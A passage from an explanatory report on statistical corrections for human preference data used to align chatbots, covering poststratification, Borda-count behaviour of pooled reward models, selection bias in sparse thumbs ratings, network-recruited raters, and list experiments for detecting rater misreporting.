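Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. Combinations of two traits explained between 7% of the variation between cells (age and politics in the US) and 50% (politics and ethnicity in the UK). These percentages overstate the problem, since the largest deviation in the US was only 2 points. The largest in the UK was 8.5 points, but one British cell had just 26 observations, and a tie rate of 10% in a cell that small has a standard error of about 6 points. Tie rates also provide little information about which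 chatbot people prefer.

Petrova and colleagues left combinations of traits out of the HUMAINE model, partly because cells defined by all three traits had a median of only 105 observations. But the Xbox poll's cells were far sparser. For future work, Petrova and colleagues suggest adding terms for pairs of traits and pulling them towards zero.

Leaving such terms out can affect how well MRP matches the population. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, re-examined a Twitter survey in which 46% of married women had kept their surname. Raking reduced the estimate for the US population to 26% and MRP to 29%. Neither method adjusted explicitly for the combination of education and decade of marriage, but raking still matched the population on it, while MRP did not.

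HUMAINE's other departure is that it averages skills, whereas textbook MRP averages probabilities. This can change the winner.

### Averaging scores or averaging choices

Suppose 40% of people favour answer A by a score gap of 3, and the other 60% favour B by 1.5. The table uses the plain Bradley–Terry model without ties.

| | Share of population | Score gap in favour of A | Chance of choosing A |
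|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | 3.00 | 95.3% |
| Group 2 | 60% | −1.50 | 18.2% |
| Average of the scores | | 0.30 | 57.4% |
| Average of the choices | | −0.04 | 49.0% |

A has the higher average score, but B gets the larger share of choices, because the logistic curve flattens at the ends. If Group 1 favoured A by 6 instead of 3, the average score gap would rise from 0.3 to 1.5, but A's share of choices would rise only from 49.0% to 50.8%.

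A poll of this population would find 49%, so the average of the choices is the right estimate of how people would vote. Averaging scores also takes account of how strongly people feel, but a Bradley–Terry score measures strength only indirectly, through how consistently a group chooses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that raters differ in how closely their choices follow their underlying preferences. A group of careful raters will therefore show larger gaps between scores than a group of careless raters with the same opinions, and will count for more in an average of scores. In HUMAINE, people over 55 declared overall ties more often than those under 35 (12.5% against 9.7%). Because $\nu$ does not vary by age, some of those extra ties may appear in the model as weaker preferences.

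HUMAINE uses both kinds of average. It pools people's choices within each group and averages skills across groups. Given the same opinions, its method would favour A if the 40% and the 60% were two age groups, but B if they were two factions within one age group.

This probably makes little difference to HUMAINE's ranking, because the logistic curve is almost straight over short distances. If the gaps vary across groups by about 0.3 around an average of 0.5, the two methods differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The problem is more serious for a reward model trained on everyone's choices together, because individuals disagree much more than demographic groups do.

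### What a pooled reward model learns

An ordinary reward model averages choices. Its training data don't identify who chose, so in the example it learns only that A wins 49% of the time, and it scores B slightly higher. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved more generally that when people differ and the data don't record how, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer drawn at random.

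The loss function shows why. If every pair of answers appears equally often, training stops changing the scores when, for each answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The right-hand side orders the answers by Borda count. The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the scores must follow the same order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows this order.

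Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the Borda order matches the order of average scores if individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every answer. The two orders can differ when an answer matters far more to some people than to others. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The students who need the grant lose much more than the others gain. Survey weights would help if the customers were richer than the target population. If 80% of both groups had high incomes, the weights would change nothing, and the chatbot would still follow the majority's mild preference.

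Borda count also depends on which other answers people saw. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three answers with average scores of 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third answer's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, the first overtakes the second, even with unlimited data. They also estimated scores for the options in 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing the mix of alternatives could reorder the options in 306 questions and change the top choice in 136. Even with a perfectly weighted pool of raters, a developer could therefore get a different ranking by sampling different answers.

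*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that later training can turn a small gap into a large change in behaviour. The best language model contains the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so with a $\beta$ of 0.1, a gap of 0.3 makes A about 20 times as likely relative to B as before. The pooled gap of −0.04 makes A about a third less likely relative to B.

Some disagreements cannot be detected in pooled comparisons. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues describe two imaginary populations comparing six chatbots. In one, the overall top three are the bottom three for 40% of people. In the other, each person's favourite is among the top three. Both populations produce the same pairwise results. Estimates for separate groups, like HUMAINE's, could reveal the 40% in the first population, but only if its members shared a recorded trait.

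### Whether reweighting can recover the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that anonymous comparisons generally cannot reveal the order of average scores, however many comparisons a developer collects. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues worked out when weighting can overcome this limit in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026). They assume that everyone's scores depend linearly on the same features of the prompt and answer. Pooled training can then recover any population-weighted average of people's preferences, provided the developer can weight each person separately on each question. If the data are anonymous and everyone counts equally, training can reproduce at most one set of preferences, whichever questions the developer asks.

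Ordinary survey weights would not be enough, because they give each person a single weight and the correct weights change from question to question. To make the pooled share for A equal the 57.4% that the average score implies, Group 1 needs 51% of the weight, although it makes up 40% of the population. On a second pair, where Group 1 favours one answer by 0.5 and Group 2 favours the other by 0.5, Group 1 needs just under 40% of the weight.

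The result shows that suitable weights exist, but not how to find them. The 51% calculation used both groups' score gaps, and a developer who already knew those gaps could average them directly.

Shirali and colleagues found a way to avoid estimating the gaps, which is to learn only from unanimous panels. Suppose each panel has two people from Group 1 and three from Group 2, and all five judge the same pair. The chance that they all choose A, divided by the chance that they all choose B, is

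$$e^{2 \times 3 \,-\, 3 \times 1.5} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$$

Dividing the exponent by five gives the average gap of 0.3, so unanimous panels favour A even though most individual choices go to B. The drawback is that a panel is unanimous less than 1% of the time. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of people, any loss that both trains the language model directly and reliably finds the average must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

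The researchers simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on their pooled labels agreed with the true average preference on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get enough unanimous labels, the researchers sampled each simulated panel repeatedly until its members agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

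Another possibility is to record how long people take to choose, as well as what they choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response time as evidence of how strongly people feel, and estimates the average preference without knowing who made each choice.

It is unclear how often the two averages diverge in practice. When people choose consistently, pooled training comes close to following the preferences of a randomly chosen person. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that following a randomly chosen person's preferences can lose almost all of the achievable benefit. The worst case occurs when a small group has strong preferences and a large majority has weak preferences the other way. They did not find this pattern in four real datasets, including one in which 2,387 people rated chatbot answers, and the losses were limited. Some people were still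 worse off than with a model that chose at random.

### From 28 chatbots to new answers

HUMAINE can use MRP because it compares the same 28 chatbots repeatedly. Each chatbot appeared in about 1,700 conversations on average, which is enough to estimate its skill and some group adjustments. In reward-model data, the items are individual answers, and most appear only once. Under the simplified pooling formula from the section on election polls, the estimate for a cell with one rater moves only 1/26 of the way from the overall average to that rater's choice. A separate adjustment for every answer in every group would therefore stay close to zero. Even good estimates of these adjustments would be of little use, because the reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged.

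The adjustments would have to be functions of the text. HUMAINE's baseline skill would become a network $r_0(x,y)$ that scores any answer $y$ to any prompt $x$. Each group $g$ would have a smaller network $u_g(x,y)$, with a penalty that keeps it near zero unless the group's choices support a difference. With $N_g$ people from each group in the target population, the final score would be

$$R(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + \frac{\sum_g N_g\, u_g(x,y)}{\sum_g N_g}$$

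Shirali and colleagues sketch a similar procedure, which is to train a reward model for each type of person, average the scores by population share, relabel the preference data with the result and then run DPO. A developer who preferred to average choices could average each group's probability of preferring A instead. In the example, the new label for A would be 57% with the first method and 49% with the second. Both methods put the population shares into the label, so training for a long time would not erase their effect, whereas it can erase the effect of a weight on the loss.

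Researchers have built parts of this:

| Work | What it estimates | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *PEBS* (2026) | Corrections to a reward model for each rater, partially pooled | Population shares |
| *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) | Several shared scoring functions, mixed differently for each rater | Population shares |
| *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) | Each demographic group's answers to survey questions, averaged by population share | Raters' own choices, since a language model generates the groups' views |

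No published reward model appears to combine partial pooling between groups with poststratification.

The method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* may be the easiest to extend. It learns shared scoring functions from everyone's comparisons, then describes each new rater with a short list of numbers that sets how much each function counts. The list can be estimated from a few comparisons. Because a rater's score is a weighted sum of the shared functions, averaging scores over a population only requires averaging the lists. The developer could use partial pooling to predict each demographic group's list from its traits, then average the lists, weighting each group by its share of the population. This would avoid training and storing a full reward model for every group.

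The data would be harder to obtain. A developer would need to know which comparisons came from the same person, in addition to the traits and population shares that any use of MRP requires. Groups would also need to judge similar prompts, or a difference in subject could be misread as a difference in taste.

The number of comparisons needed grows quickly. HUMAINE's traits define 96 cells, 36 in the US and 60 in the UK. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people in each cell prefer the longer of two answers, to within 5 percentage points, on ten kinds of prompt. Without pooling, each estimate takes about 400 comparisons, so the total is 384,000, or 16 times as many as HUMAINE collected. If partial pooling saved as much as it did in Kim's smallest Korean samples, about 96,000 would be enough, but only for this one feature of the answers.

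It would also be hard to tell whether the correction had worked. Developers usually compare reward models by how well they predict held-out individual choices. *Survey statistics: individualism doesn't work even when weighted* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes research in which this test ranked models quite differently from a test of how well they estimated the population average. Weighting the individual predictions to match the population did not solve the problem. A more direct check would be to show a separate random sample of the public a few hundred pairs of answers and compare the share choosing each answer with the model's estimate.

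## Correcting for who chooses to give feedback

Many chatbots let users click thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, but few do. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers at Google who used the company's internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. If people mostly rate when they are annoyed, the ratings will understate how satisfied users are. This is an especially direct form of opinion-dependent nonresponse, because a user's opinion of an answer affects whether they rate it. Weighting by age or education won't fix this, because the same person may rate a bad answer and ignore a good one.

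Two methods from 2026 try to model who gives feedback, one for thumbs ratings and the other for raters who belong to social or other networks.

### Weighting by the chance of a rating

Suppose users are satisfied with 8,000 of 10,000 conversations. They rate 2% of those and 10% of the rest, which produces 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although users were satisfied with 80% of the conversations.

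Inverse-probability weighting divides each rating by the chance that the user would give it. A thumbs up then stands for 1/0.02 = 50 conversations and a thumbs down for 1/0.10 = 10, which recovers the right answer:

$$\hat q = \frac{160 \times 50}{160 \times 50 + 200 \times 10} = 80\%$$

The developer doesn't normally know these rates. The estimate depends on their ratio, $\kappa$, which is how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to rate as satisfied ones:

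$$\hat q = \frac{160\,\kappa}{160\,\kappa + 200}$$

The table shows the result for four values of $\kappa$.

| Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | $\kappa$ | Estimated share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 3.6% | 1 | 44% |
| 2.6% | 5.2% | 2 | 62% |
| 2.0% | 10.0% | 5 | 80% |
| 1.8% | 18.0% | 10 | 89% |

All four rows would produce 160 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down from 10,000 conversations, so no analysis of these counts alone can show which row is true.

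Training a reward model requires less information, because the model only has to rank answers. If $\kappa$ is the same for every answer, selective rating lowers the log-odds of a thumbs up by $\log \kappa$ for all of them. In this example, a model trained to predict raw thumbs would score every answer 1.61 too low but still rank them correctly. The ranking can be wrong when $\kappa$ varies between answers. Suppose answer A satisfies 80% of users and answer B satisfies 60%. With a $\kappa$ of 5 for both, 44% of A's ratings are positive and 23% of B's. But if B's faults bother people so little that its dissatisfied users rate no more often than its satisfied ones, 60% of B's ratings are positive and B ranks above A.

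### A model of sparse ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to supply the missing information with a three-stage method developed at Cisco. The method first groups conversations by topic, using numerical representations of each prompt's meaning. A statistical model then estimates the share of satisfied users in each topic, with partial pooling between topics. Finally, the method averages these shares, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations, including unrated ones. This last step is poststratification with topics instead of demographic cells.

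The second stage has to deal with the problem in the table above. For a topic with $n$ conversations, a share $q$ of satisfied users and a rating rate $r$ among them, the expected counts are

$$\text{thumbs up} = n\,q\,r, \qquad \text{thumbs down} = n\,(1-q)\,\kappa\, r$$

The developer knows $n$ and both counts, but has two equations in three unknowns. The simplest version of the model assumes $\kappa$ is 1 within each topic. It therefore corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for unhappy users rating more often.

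The preferred version uses prior distributions to add outside information about how people use rating buttons. The priors assume that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often. They are loose, with roughly two thirds of the prior probability between 4% and 12% for satisfied users' rating rate, and between 1.4 and 4.6 for the ratio. The researchers put no informative prior on satisfaction itself.

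They tested the method on simulated ratings, because with real ones they would not have known the right answer. They took 5,000 prompts with four answers each from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the answers, and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which 62.5% of the answers received. They dropped about half of the answers because the topic software could not place them in any group, which left 10,232 answers in 18 topics. For each topic, they drew the probability that a satisfied user would leave a rating from between 2% and 12%, and $\kappa$ from between 1 and a maximum that they varied. The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth, in percentage points.

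| Maximum $\kappa$ | Raw ratings | Weighting by topic only | Model with outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

In the main test, which used a maximum of 10, estimated satisfaction was 26% from the raw ratings and 55% from the full model. But when unhappy users were no more likely to rate than happy ones, the correction made the estimate worse, because the model still adjusted for a difference.

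A developer who ignored the ratings and always guessed 50% would have been off by 12.5 points in every row. The model clearly beat that guess in only two of the four rows. The researchers also tested only one true level of satisfaction, so the results don't show that the method could distinguish a system that satisfies 60% of users from one that satisfies 90%.

The outside information was also unusually accurate, because the simulator drew rating rates that averaged 7%, exactly where the prior was centred. In the example with 10,000 conversations, satisfied users rate only 2% of the time. If we treat those conversations as a single topic and assume beforehand that every level of satisfaction is equally likely, the same priors give an estimate of about 54% satisfaction, with a 95% interval from 30% to 78%. The true figure is 80%, just outside that interval.

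Morandi and Viswanathan recommend that developers set the priors from their own records. The shortcut is to assume that about half of users are satisfied, double the number of thumbs up per conversation to get the rating rate, and divide thumbs down by thumbs up to get $\kappa$. They argue that this is not circular, because the priors are wide enough to allow for other levels of satisfaction. But the centre of the priors implies 50% satisfaction whatever the records show. In the example, the shortcut gives a rating rate of 3.2% and a $\kappa$ of 1.25, which the formula converts back to exactly 50% satisfaction. The method might still detect later changes in satisfaction, but its estimate of the overall level would depend heavily on the initial assumption.

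Detecting a change also requires rating habits to stay the same. The researchers say the priors can be reused for new models as long as the rating buttons don't change, but evidence from Anthropic's chatbot Claude gives a reason for caution. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that among conversations with user feedback, the share that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell how much of the increase came from changes in who was giving feedback.

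The Cisco method's wide intervals are a strength. In 50 repeated simulations, its 95% interval always contained the true value, while the simpler model's interval never did. But the typical interval was 40 points wide, which is too wide for most decisions about which version of a chatbot is better.

### Raters who belong to networks

*Graph-Preference Learning*, presented at ICML in 2026, is about raters connected through friendships, institutions, places or online platforms. Well-connected groups are easier to reach and hear about rating work more often, so they supply more of the data. An ordinary reward model then learns their preferences more thoroughly than those of people at the edge of the network.

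Survey researchers have studied the clearest case of this, respondent-driven sampling, in which participants recruit one another. Douglas Heckathorn introduced the method in 1997, and it is used to reach groups that have no membership list, such as migrants or people at risk of HIV. A few initial participants invite people they know, who invite others in turn, so people with many contacts are more likely to be invited. *Partially Directed Configuration Model with Homophily and Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2025) describes a common approximation that treats the chance of selection as proportional to the number of contacts, so each person's weight is one divided by that number.

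Suppose half the target population has 20 contacts each and the other half has 5. Recruiting raters through contacts would produce a pool in which 80% are from the well-connected group. If 70% of that group prefer answer A, compared with 30% of the other, the pool's share for A is 62%. Weights of 1/20 and 1/5 give the two groups equal influence and lower the share to 50%. But if the well-connected raters remember only 10 of their 20 contacts, their group gets two thirds of the total weight and the estimate is 57%.

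*Graph-Preference Learning* applies the same general idea to reward models. It weights each rater's feedback using information about their relationships to other raters, so that the trained model better reflects the developer's chosen target population. In experiments on simulated networks and on language-model preference data, the method recovered the target population's preferences more accurately than standard training and reduced performance gaps between language groups. The smaller gaps suggest that the method could help developers better represent speakers of less common languages, who may be poorly connected to the platforms where developers find raters.

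Correcting for connections requires a model of how people enter the pool, and the survey literature gives several reasons it might be wrong. *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (2026) notes that the usual weights require people to report accurately how many contacts they have, and that recruitment must typically run for at least six waves before the choice of initial participants stops mattering. Relationships can also run one way. For example, thousands of people may know of a popular blogger who could never invite them.

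Recruiters may also choose which of their contacts to invite. If raters who like blunt answers invite friends who share that taste, the pool will contain too many such people even when everyone has the same number of contacts. *Identification of homophily and preferential recruitment in respondent-driven sampling* (2015) explains why this is hard to detect. Recruiters may resemble the people they recruit because similar people tend to know one another, because recruiters favour similar people, for both reasons or for neither. Only the favouritism is a fault in the recruitment, but the chain of invitations alone isn't enough to tell it apart from the other explanations.

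### How this differs from demographic weighting

Demographic weighting compares the pool with known figures for the population. In *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, for example, the quotas came from figures for US adults, which could be out of date but which anyone can look up. No census records how often dissatisfied chatbot users click a feedback button, or how many of a rater's friends would have accepted an invitation.

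The selection models compensate by correcting differences that demographic weights miss. If every age group in the thumbs example has the same satisfaction and the same rating habits, weighting by age leaves the estimate at 44%, whereas the right value of $\kappa$ raises it to 80%. Network weights can help when well-connected people differ in opinion from others of the same age and education, but not when, among equally well-connected people, those with strong opinions are more likely to respond. A developer can combine the approaches, but a wrong assumption about who responds can make the estimate worse than no correction would, as it did in the first row of the Cisco results.

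The Cisco study also shows that a model can fit the ratings well and still misestimate satisfaction. Morandi and Viswanathan tested how well their models predicted the rating counts in topics left out of the fitting. The model with outside information and the one that assumed a $\kappa$ of 1 predicted almost equally well, but the first missed true satisfaction by 8 points and the second by 26. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest dividing the topics more finely and checking whether the estimate changes. This could reveal some errors, but if every topic in the thumbs example had the same satisfaction and the same rating habits, the estimate would stay at 44% however finely the developer divided them.

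### Asking a random sample

To find out what silent users think, the developer has to ask some of them. Suppose the chatbot asks for a rating after 1,000 conversations chosen at random. If everyone answers, the developer learns without a selection model that about 80% are satisfied, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The developer can also estimate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users volunteer ratings. Users volunteered a thumbs up in 1.6% of conversations, so satisfied users rate about 1.6/0.8 = 2% of the time. The same calculation gives 10% for dissatisfied users. The developer can then use these rates to correct the far more numerous volunteered ratings.

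Estimating rates that vary by topic takes more data. Surveying roughly 400 people on each of 18 topics would take about 7,200 answers and give a margin of error of about 4 points per topic, though partial pooling could reduce the number of answers needed.

Not everyone will answer. If 40% of satisfied users and 60% of dissatisfied ones respond, the developer gets 440 answers, 73% of them positive. That is much closer to the truth than 44%, but the 560 who ignored the request could all be satisfied or all dissatisfied, so from the answers alone the developer can conclude only that satisfaction is between 32% and 88%. The developer can learn more by offering a small reward to a randomly chosen half of the sample. If the reward raises the response rate and also changes the share of positive answers, the people who usually stay silent have different opinions from those who respond.

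Morandi and Viswanathan propose a different check, in which people judge a small set of conversations and their average is compared with the model's estimate. This works if the developer wants to know whether answers meet a fixed standard. It is less suitable for measuring satisfaction, because an outside judge who reads a recipe doesn't know whether the user liked the meal.

Another option is to infer satisfaction from what users write next. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. But about 7% of turns were negative and only 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise found that negative feedback was common in later messages and positive feedback rare. Users have to point out a mistake to get it fixed, but they can leave without comment when an answer is good. Follow-up messages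 therefore provide more data, but we still need to know who stays silent.

Random requests for feedback can also collect comparisons for training. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two responses. To use such choices as a check, the developer would need to select conversations at random and record which requests users ignored. Some people will click either answer just to dismiss the request. If the chatbot also randomises which answer appears on the left, real preferences should favour each side equally often. A clear surplus of clicks on one side would then suggest that some users are not reading the answers.

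## List experiments as a test for misreporting by raters

Random sampling reduces bias in who answers, but the people sampled may still misreport. A paid rater who prefers the crude joke to the polite refusal, but marks the refusal, may also deny having done so when asked. A list experiment can estimate how common this is without asking anyone to admit it. People see several statements and report only how many are true of them. A random half also sees a sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people it applies to. The survey researcher Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in 1984 to study drug use (Blair, Coppock and Moor 2020, *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*).

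No published study appears to have given a list experiment to people who rate AI answers. The case for doing so rests on the method's record in opinion surveys and on one recent experiment with online workers who do this kind of job.

### A list for raters

A developer could ask raters about the last comparison they judged. Half of them, chosen at random, would see the first four of these statements, and the other half would see all five in random order:

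1. I already knew a lot about the subject.
2. I learned something new from at least one answer.
3. I read the answer on the right first.
4. I read part of an answer aloud.
5. I chose the answer that agreed with me although the other was more accurate.

If the average count is 1.60 on the short list and 1.95 on the long one, the fifth statement accounts for the extra 0.35, so it is true of about 35% of raters. With $\bar Y$ for an average count and $\bar D$ for the share who say yes to a direct question, the estimates are

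$$\hat\pi = \bar Y_{\text{long}} - \bar Y_{\text{short}}, \qquad \text{concealed share} = \hat\pi - \bar D$$

If 30% admit the behaviour when asked directly, the concealed share is 5 percentage points.

Of the four other statements, the first two tend not to be true together, which keeps most counts away from zero and four. All five statements concern how the rater worked, so the sensitive one doesn't stand out. The developer also cannot look up whether they are true. If the four were about the prompt's subject or the length of the answers, the developer could check the stored comparison, count how many were true, and subtract that number from each rater's count.

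The fifth statement also limits what the experiment can detect. A rater who mistakenly believed the agreeable answer was more accurate would not count this statement. The list hides each rater's answers from other people, so it can't reveal a bias that the rater doesn't notice.

### When the counts mislead

The estimate is right only if raters count truthfully and the fifth statement doesn't change how they count the others. The second condition could fail if the fifth statement makes the survey look like an audit. If one in twenty raters responds by leaving a true statement about something else out of the count, the estimate falls by 5 points, which would hide all the concealment in the example.

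The second condition is most likely to fail at the ends of the scale. A rater for whom all five statements are true can answer truthfully only by reporting five, which reveals that the sensitive statement is true. If the first four statements are true of 5% of raters, the sensitive fifth is also true of 35% of that group, and everyone who should report five reports four, the estimate drops by 1.75 percentage points. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale when the embarrassing answer is "no". If the list includes "I checked the facts in both answers", a rater who reports zero reveals that they didn't check.

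Careless answers usually push the estimate up. An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, worked out the effect when a share $p$ of people in both groups pick a count at random. With four ordinary statements, random counts average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, so these people look as if half of them had counted the sensitive statement. If the true share is $\pi$, the estimate becomes

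$$(1-p)\,\pi + \frac{p}{2} = \pi + \frac{p(1-2\pi)}{2}$$

If 10% of raters carelessly answer the list question at random, a behaviour that nobody engages in would appear to have a rate of 5%. If the same raters also answered the direct question at random, both estimates would have the same error, which would cancel when they were compared. But careless raters might just as easily click "no" every time on the direct question, and the developer would then wrongly conclude that raters were concealing the behaviour.

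An and Liu also point out that matching results from a direct question and a list experiment do not prove that raters answered honestly. For example, 20 of 100 raters may have chosen the agreeable answer. If five of them deny it when asked directly and five of the other 80 wrongly say yes, the direct question and an accurate list experiment both give 20%.

How often published experiments meet these conditions depends on the test. Adding a statement can only leave a person's count the same or raise it by one, which limits how far the two groups' counts can differ. Blair and colleagues found that 160 of 166 experiments passed a test based on this idea. An and Liu used a more demanding test, which checks whether any combination of a true share and random carelessness could have produced the full pattern of counts. At the usual 5% significance level, it rejected 10 to 12 of 19 questions from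 five published articles, depending on how much carelessness it allowed for. The first test catches only gross failures. The second may reject data because people were careless in a way it doesn't account for. Blair and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may be reluctant to publish experiments that fail.

### The "shy" Trump voters

During the 2016 election, some commentators suspected that people were hiding their support for Donald Trump from pollsters. Coppock (2017), in *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?*, tested this with a list experiment in an online survey of 5,290 American adults from September 2016. Asked directly, 32.5% said they would vote for Trump. Later, half saw a list of three policies, such as a ban on assault weapons, and counted how many they would vote for. The other half did the same with a vote for Trump added to the list. The average counts were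 1.548 and 1.843, giving an estimate of 29.6% support for Trump.

Estimated support for Trump was therefore lower with the list than with the direct question. *Errata On Coppock (2017)* gives the difference as 3.0 points with a standard error of 3.3, which is well within chance. Among people who had not named Trump when asked directly, the list estimate of his support was only 3.3%. Coppock also compared the two methods in 25 groups and, after adjusting for respondents' traits, found only one statistically significant difference, which was in the opposite direction from what shyness would produce.

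This is good evidence against a large hidden vote, but a small one could have mattered. If 1.5% of people supported Trump and told pollsters they supported Hillary Clinton, her lead would have looked 3 points too large, which is about how much the polls overstated it on average. A test with a standard error of 3.3 points could not reliably detect a hidden vote of 1.5%. Coppock also notes that the result may apply only to online surveys, where no interviewer is listening.

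One of Coppock's checks failed. Among people who openly supported Trump, the list estimate of his support should have been 100%, but it was 85.7%, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. Carelessness would explain that figure if 29% of this group gave random counts. But the same rate of carelessness among everyone else would have raised their estimate to at least 14%, far above the 3.3% Coppock found. Something else must have gone wrong as well, such as people changing their other answers when Trump appeared on the list.

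Enns, Lagodny and Schuldt (2017) disagreed, arguing in *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Polls* that hidden supporters did matter. In two surveys they ran in October 2016, more than 20% of respondents named neither Clinton nor Trump, according to Good Authority's *Why the polls missed in 2016*. These respondents may have been shy, but they may also have been undecided or planning to vote for someone else. Boyle, Dayton and colleagues (2023), in *The Shy Respondent and Propensity to Participate in Surveys*, concluded that the evidence doesn't support concealed voting intentions as the explanation for the similar polling errors in 2020.

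### How much people usually conceal

Blair and colleagues collected list experiments conducted through 2017 and compared 264 of them with direct questions on the same topics. The table shows some of the averages, with corrections from *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. A positive number means more people said yes to the direct question than the list implied.

| Topic | Experiments | Direct question minus list, in points | 95% interval |
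|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 21 | +14.2 | 7 to 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 |
| Having voted | 10 | +7 | −1 to 14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 | −2.4 to 9.5 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to 4 |

Most of the averages are below 10 points, and the researchers were surprised to find little sign that people conceal prejudice. But individual topics can differ from the average. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (Aksoy, Carpenter and Sansone, 2022) found that Americans in an online survey overstated their support for transgender people at work by 6 to 7 points.

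Whether raters conceal anything probably depends on who they work for. Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport a sensitive answer only when they have some person or organisation in mind, think it could find out their answer, think it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. A contractor for an AI company could easily meet all four conditions, because the company stores each choice under the contractor's name, has written guidelines on what it wants, and can stop offering work. An anonymous visitor to Chatbot Arena has much less to fear. A list experiment addresses only the second condition, by making the answer harder to find out, and it works only if raters understand and trust the design.

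Most evidence on list experiments compares them with another survey method rather than with the truth. *Can a List Experiment Improve Validity of Abortion Measurement?* explains that researchers typically assume the higher estimate of a stigmatised behaviour is the better one. By its own criteria, the 2026 review *Unraveling honest responding* found that lists reduced bias in 52% of experiments. *Addressing sensitivity bias in survey questions on sexual behaviour* describes a South African survey that used a list to measure HIV status, for which the true rate was known. Many people refused to answer, and the list estimate was no closer to the true rate than the estimate from a direct question.

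### How many raters it takes

List experiments are imprecise because only half the raters see the sensitive statement, and their answers to it are mixed with their answers to the others. If counts have a standard deviation of $s$ in both groups and $n$ raters take part, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n/2}+\frac{s^2}{n/2}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt n}$$

With 1,000 raters and a standard deviation of 1 in the item counts, the standard error of the list estimate is 6.3 percentage points. For a direct question to which 30% say yes, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/1000}$, or 1.4 points. The list experiment would need about 19 times as many raters to be equally precise. Blair and colleagues put the ratio at about 14 for a typical experiment.

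For estimating how common a behaviour is, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only when the direct question's bias is larger than the list's extra noise. Blair and colleagues estimate that, in a typical experiment, the bias must exceed 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 people, or 3.9 with 2,000. By this standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

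Showing that concealment exists takes far more people. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Detecting 5 points of misreporting therefore requires a standard error of no more than about 1.8 points. For a single statement, that takes about 12,500 raters, even if we ignore the small error in the direct question. The table applies the same calculation to three groups of raters from earlier sections. The last column assumes that each rater answers two lists.

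| Raters | Number | Smallest detectable misreporting, one list | With two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's contractors | about 40 | 89 points | 63 points |
| PRISM's participants | 1,500 | 14 points | 10 points |
| HUMAINE's participants | 23,404 | 3.7 points | 2.6 points |

In a double list experiment, every rater sees two lists with different ordinary statements. Half the raters see the sensitive statement on the first list, and the other half see it on the second. The researcher averages the two estimates, which roughly halves the variance. Blair and colleagues report that well-chosen ordinary statements can reduce the variance by 40 to 55%.

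Another saving comes from combining the list with the direct question. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2014), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, assume that nobody confesses falsely. The researcher can then believe everyone who says yes and use the list only for those who say no:

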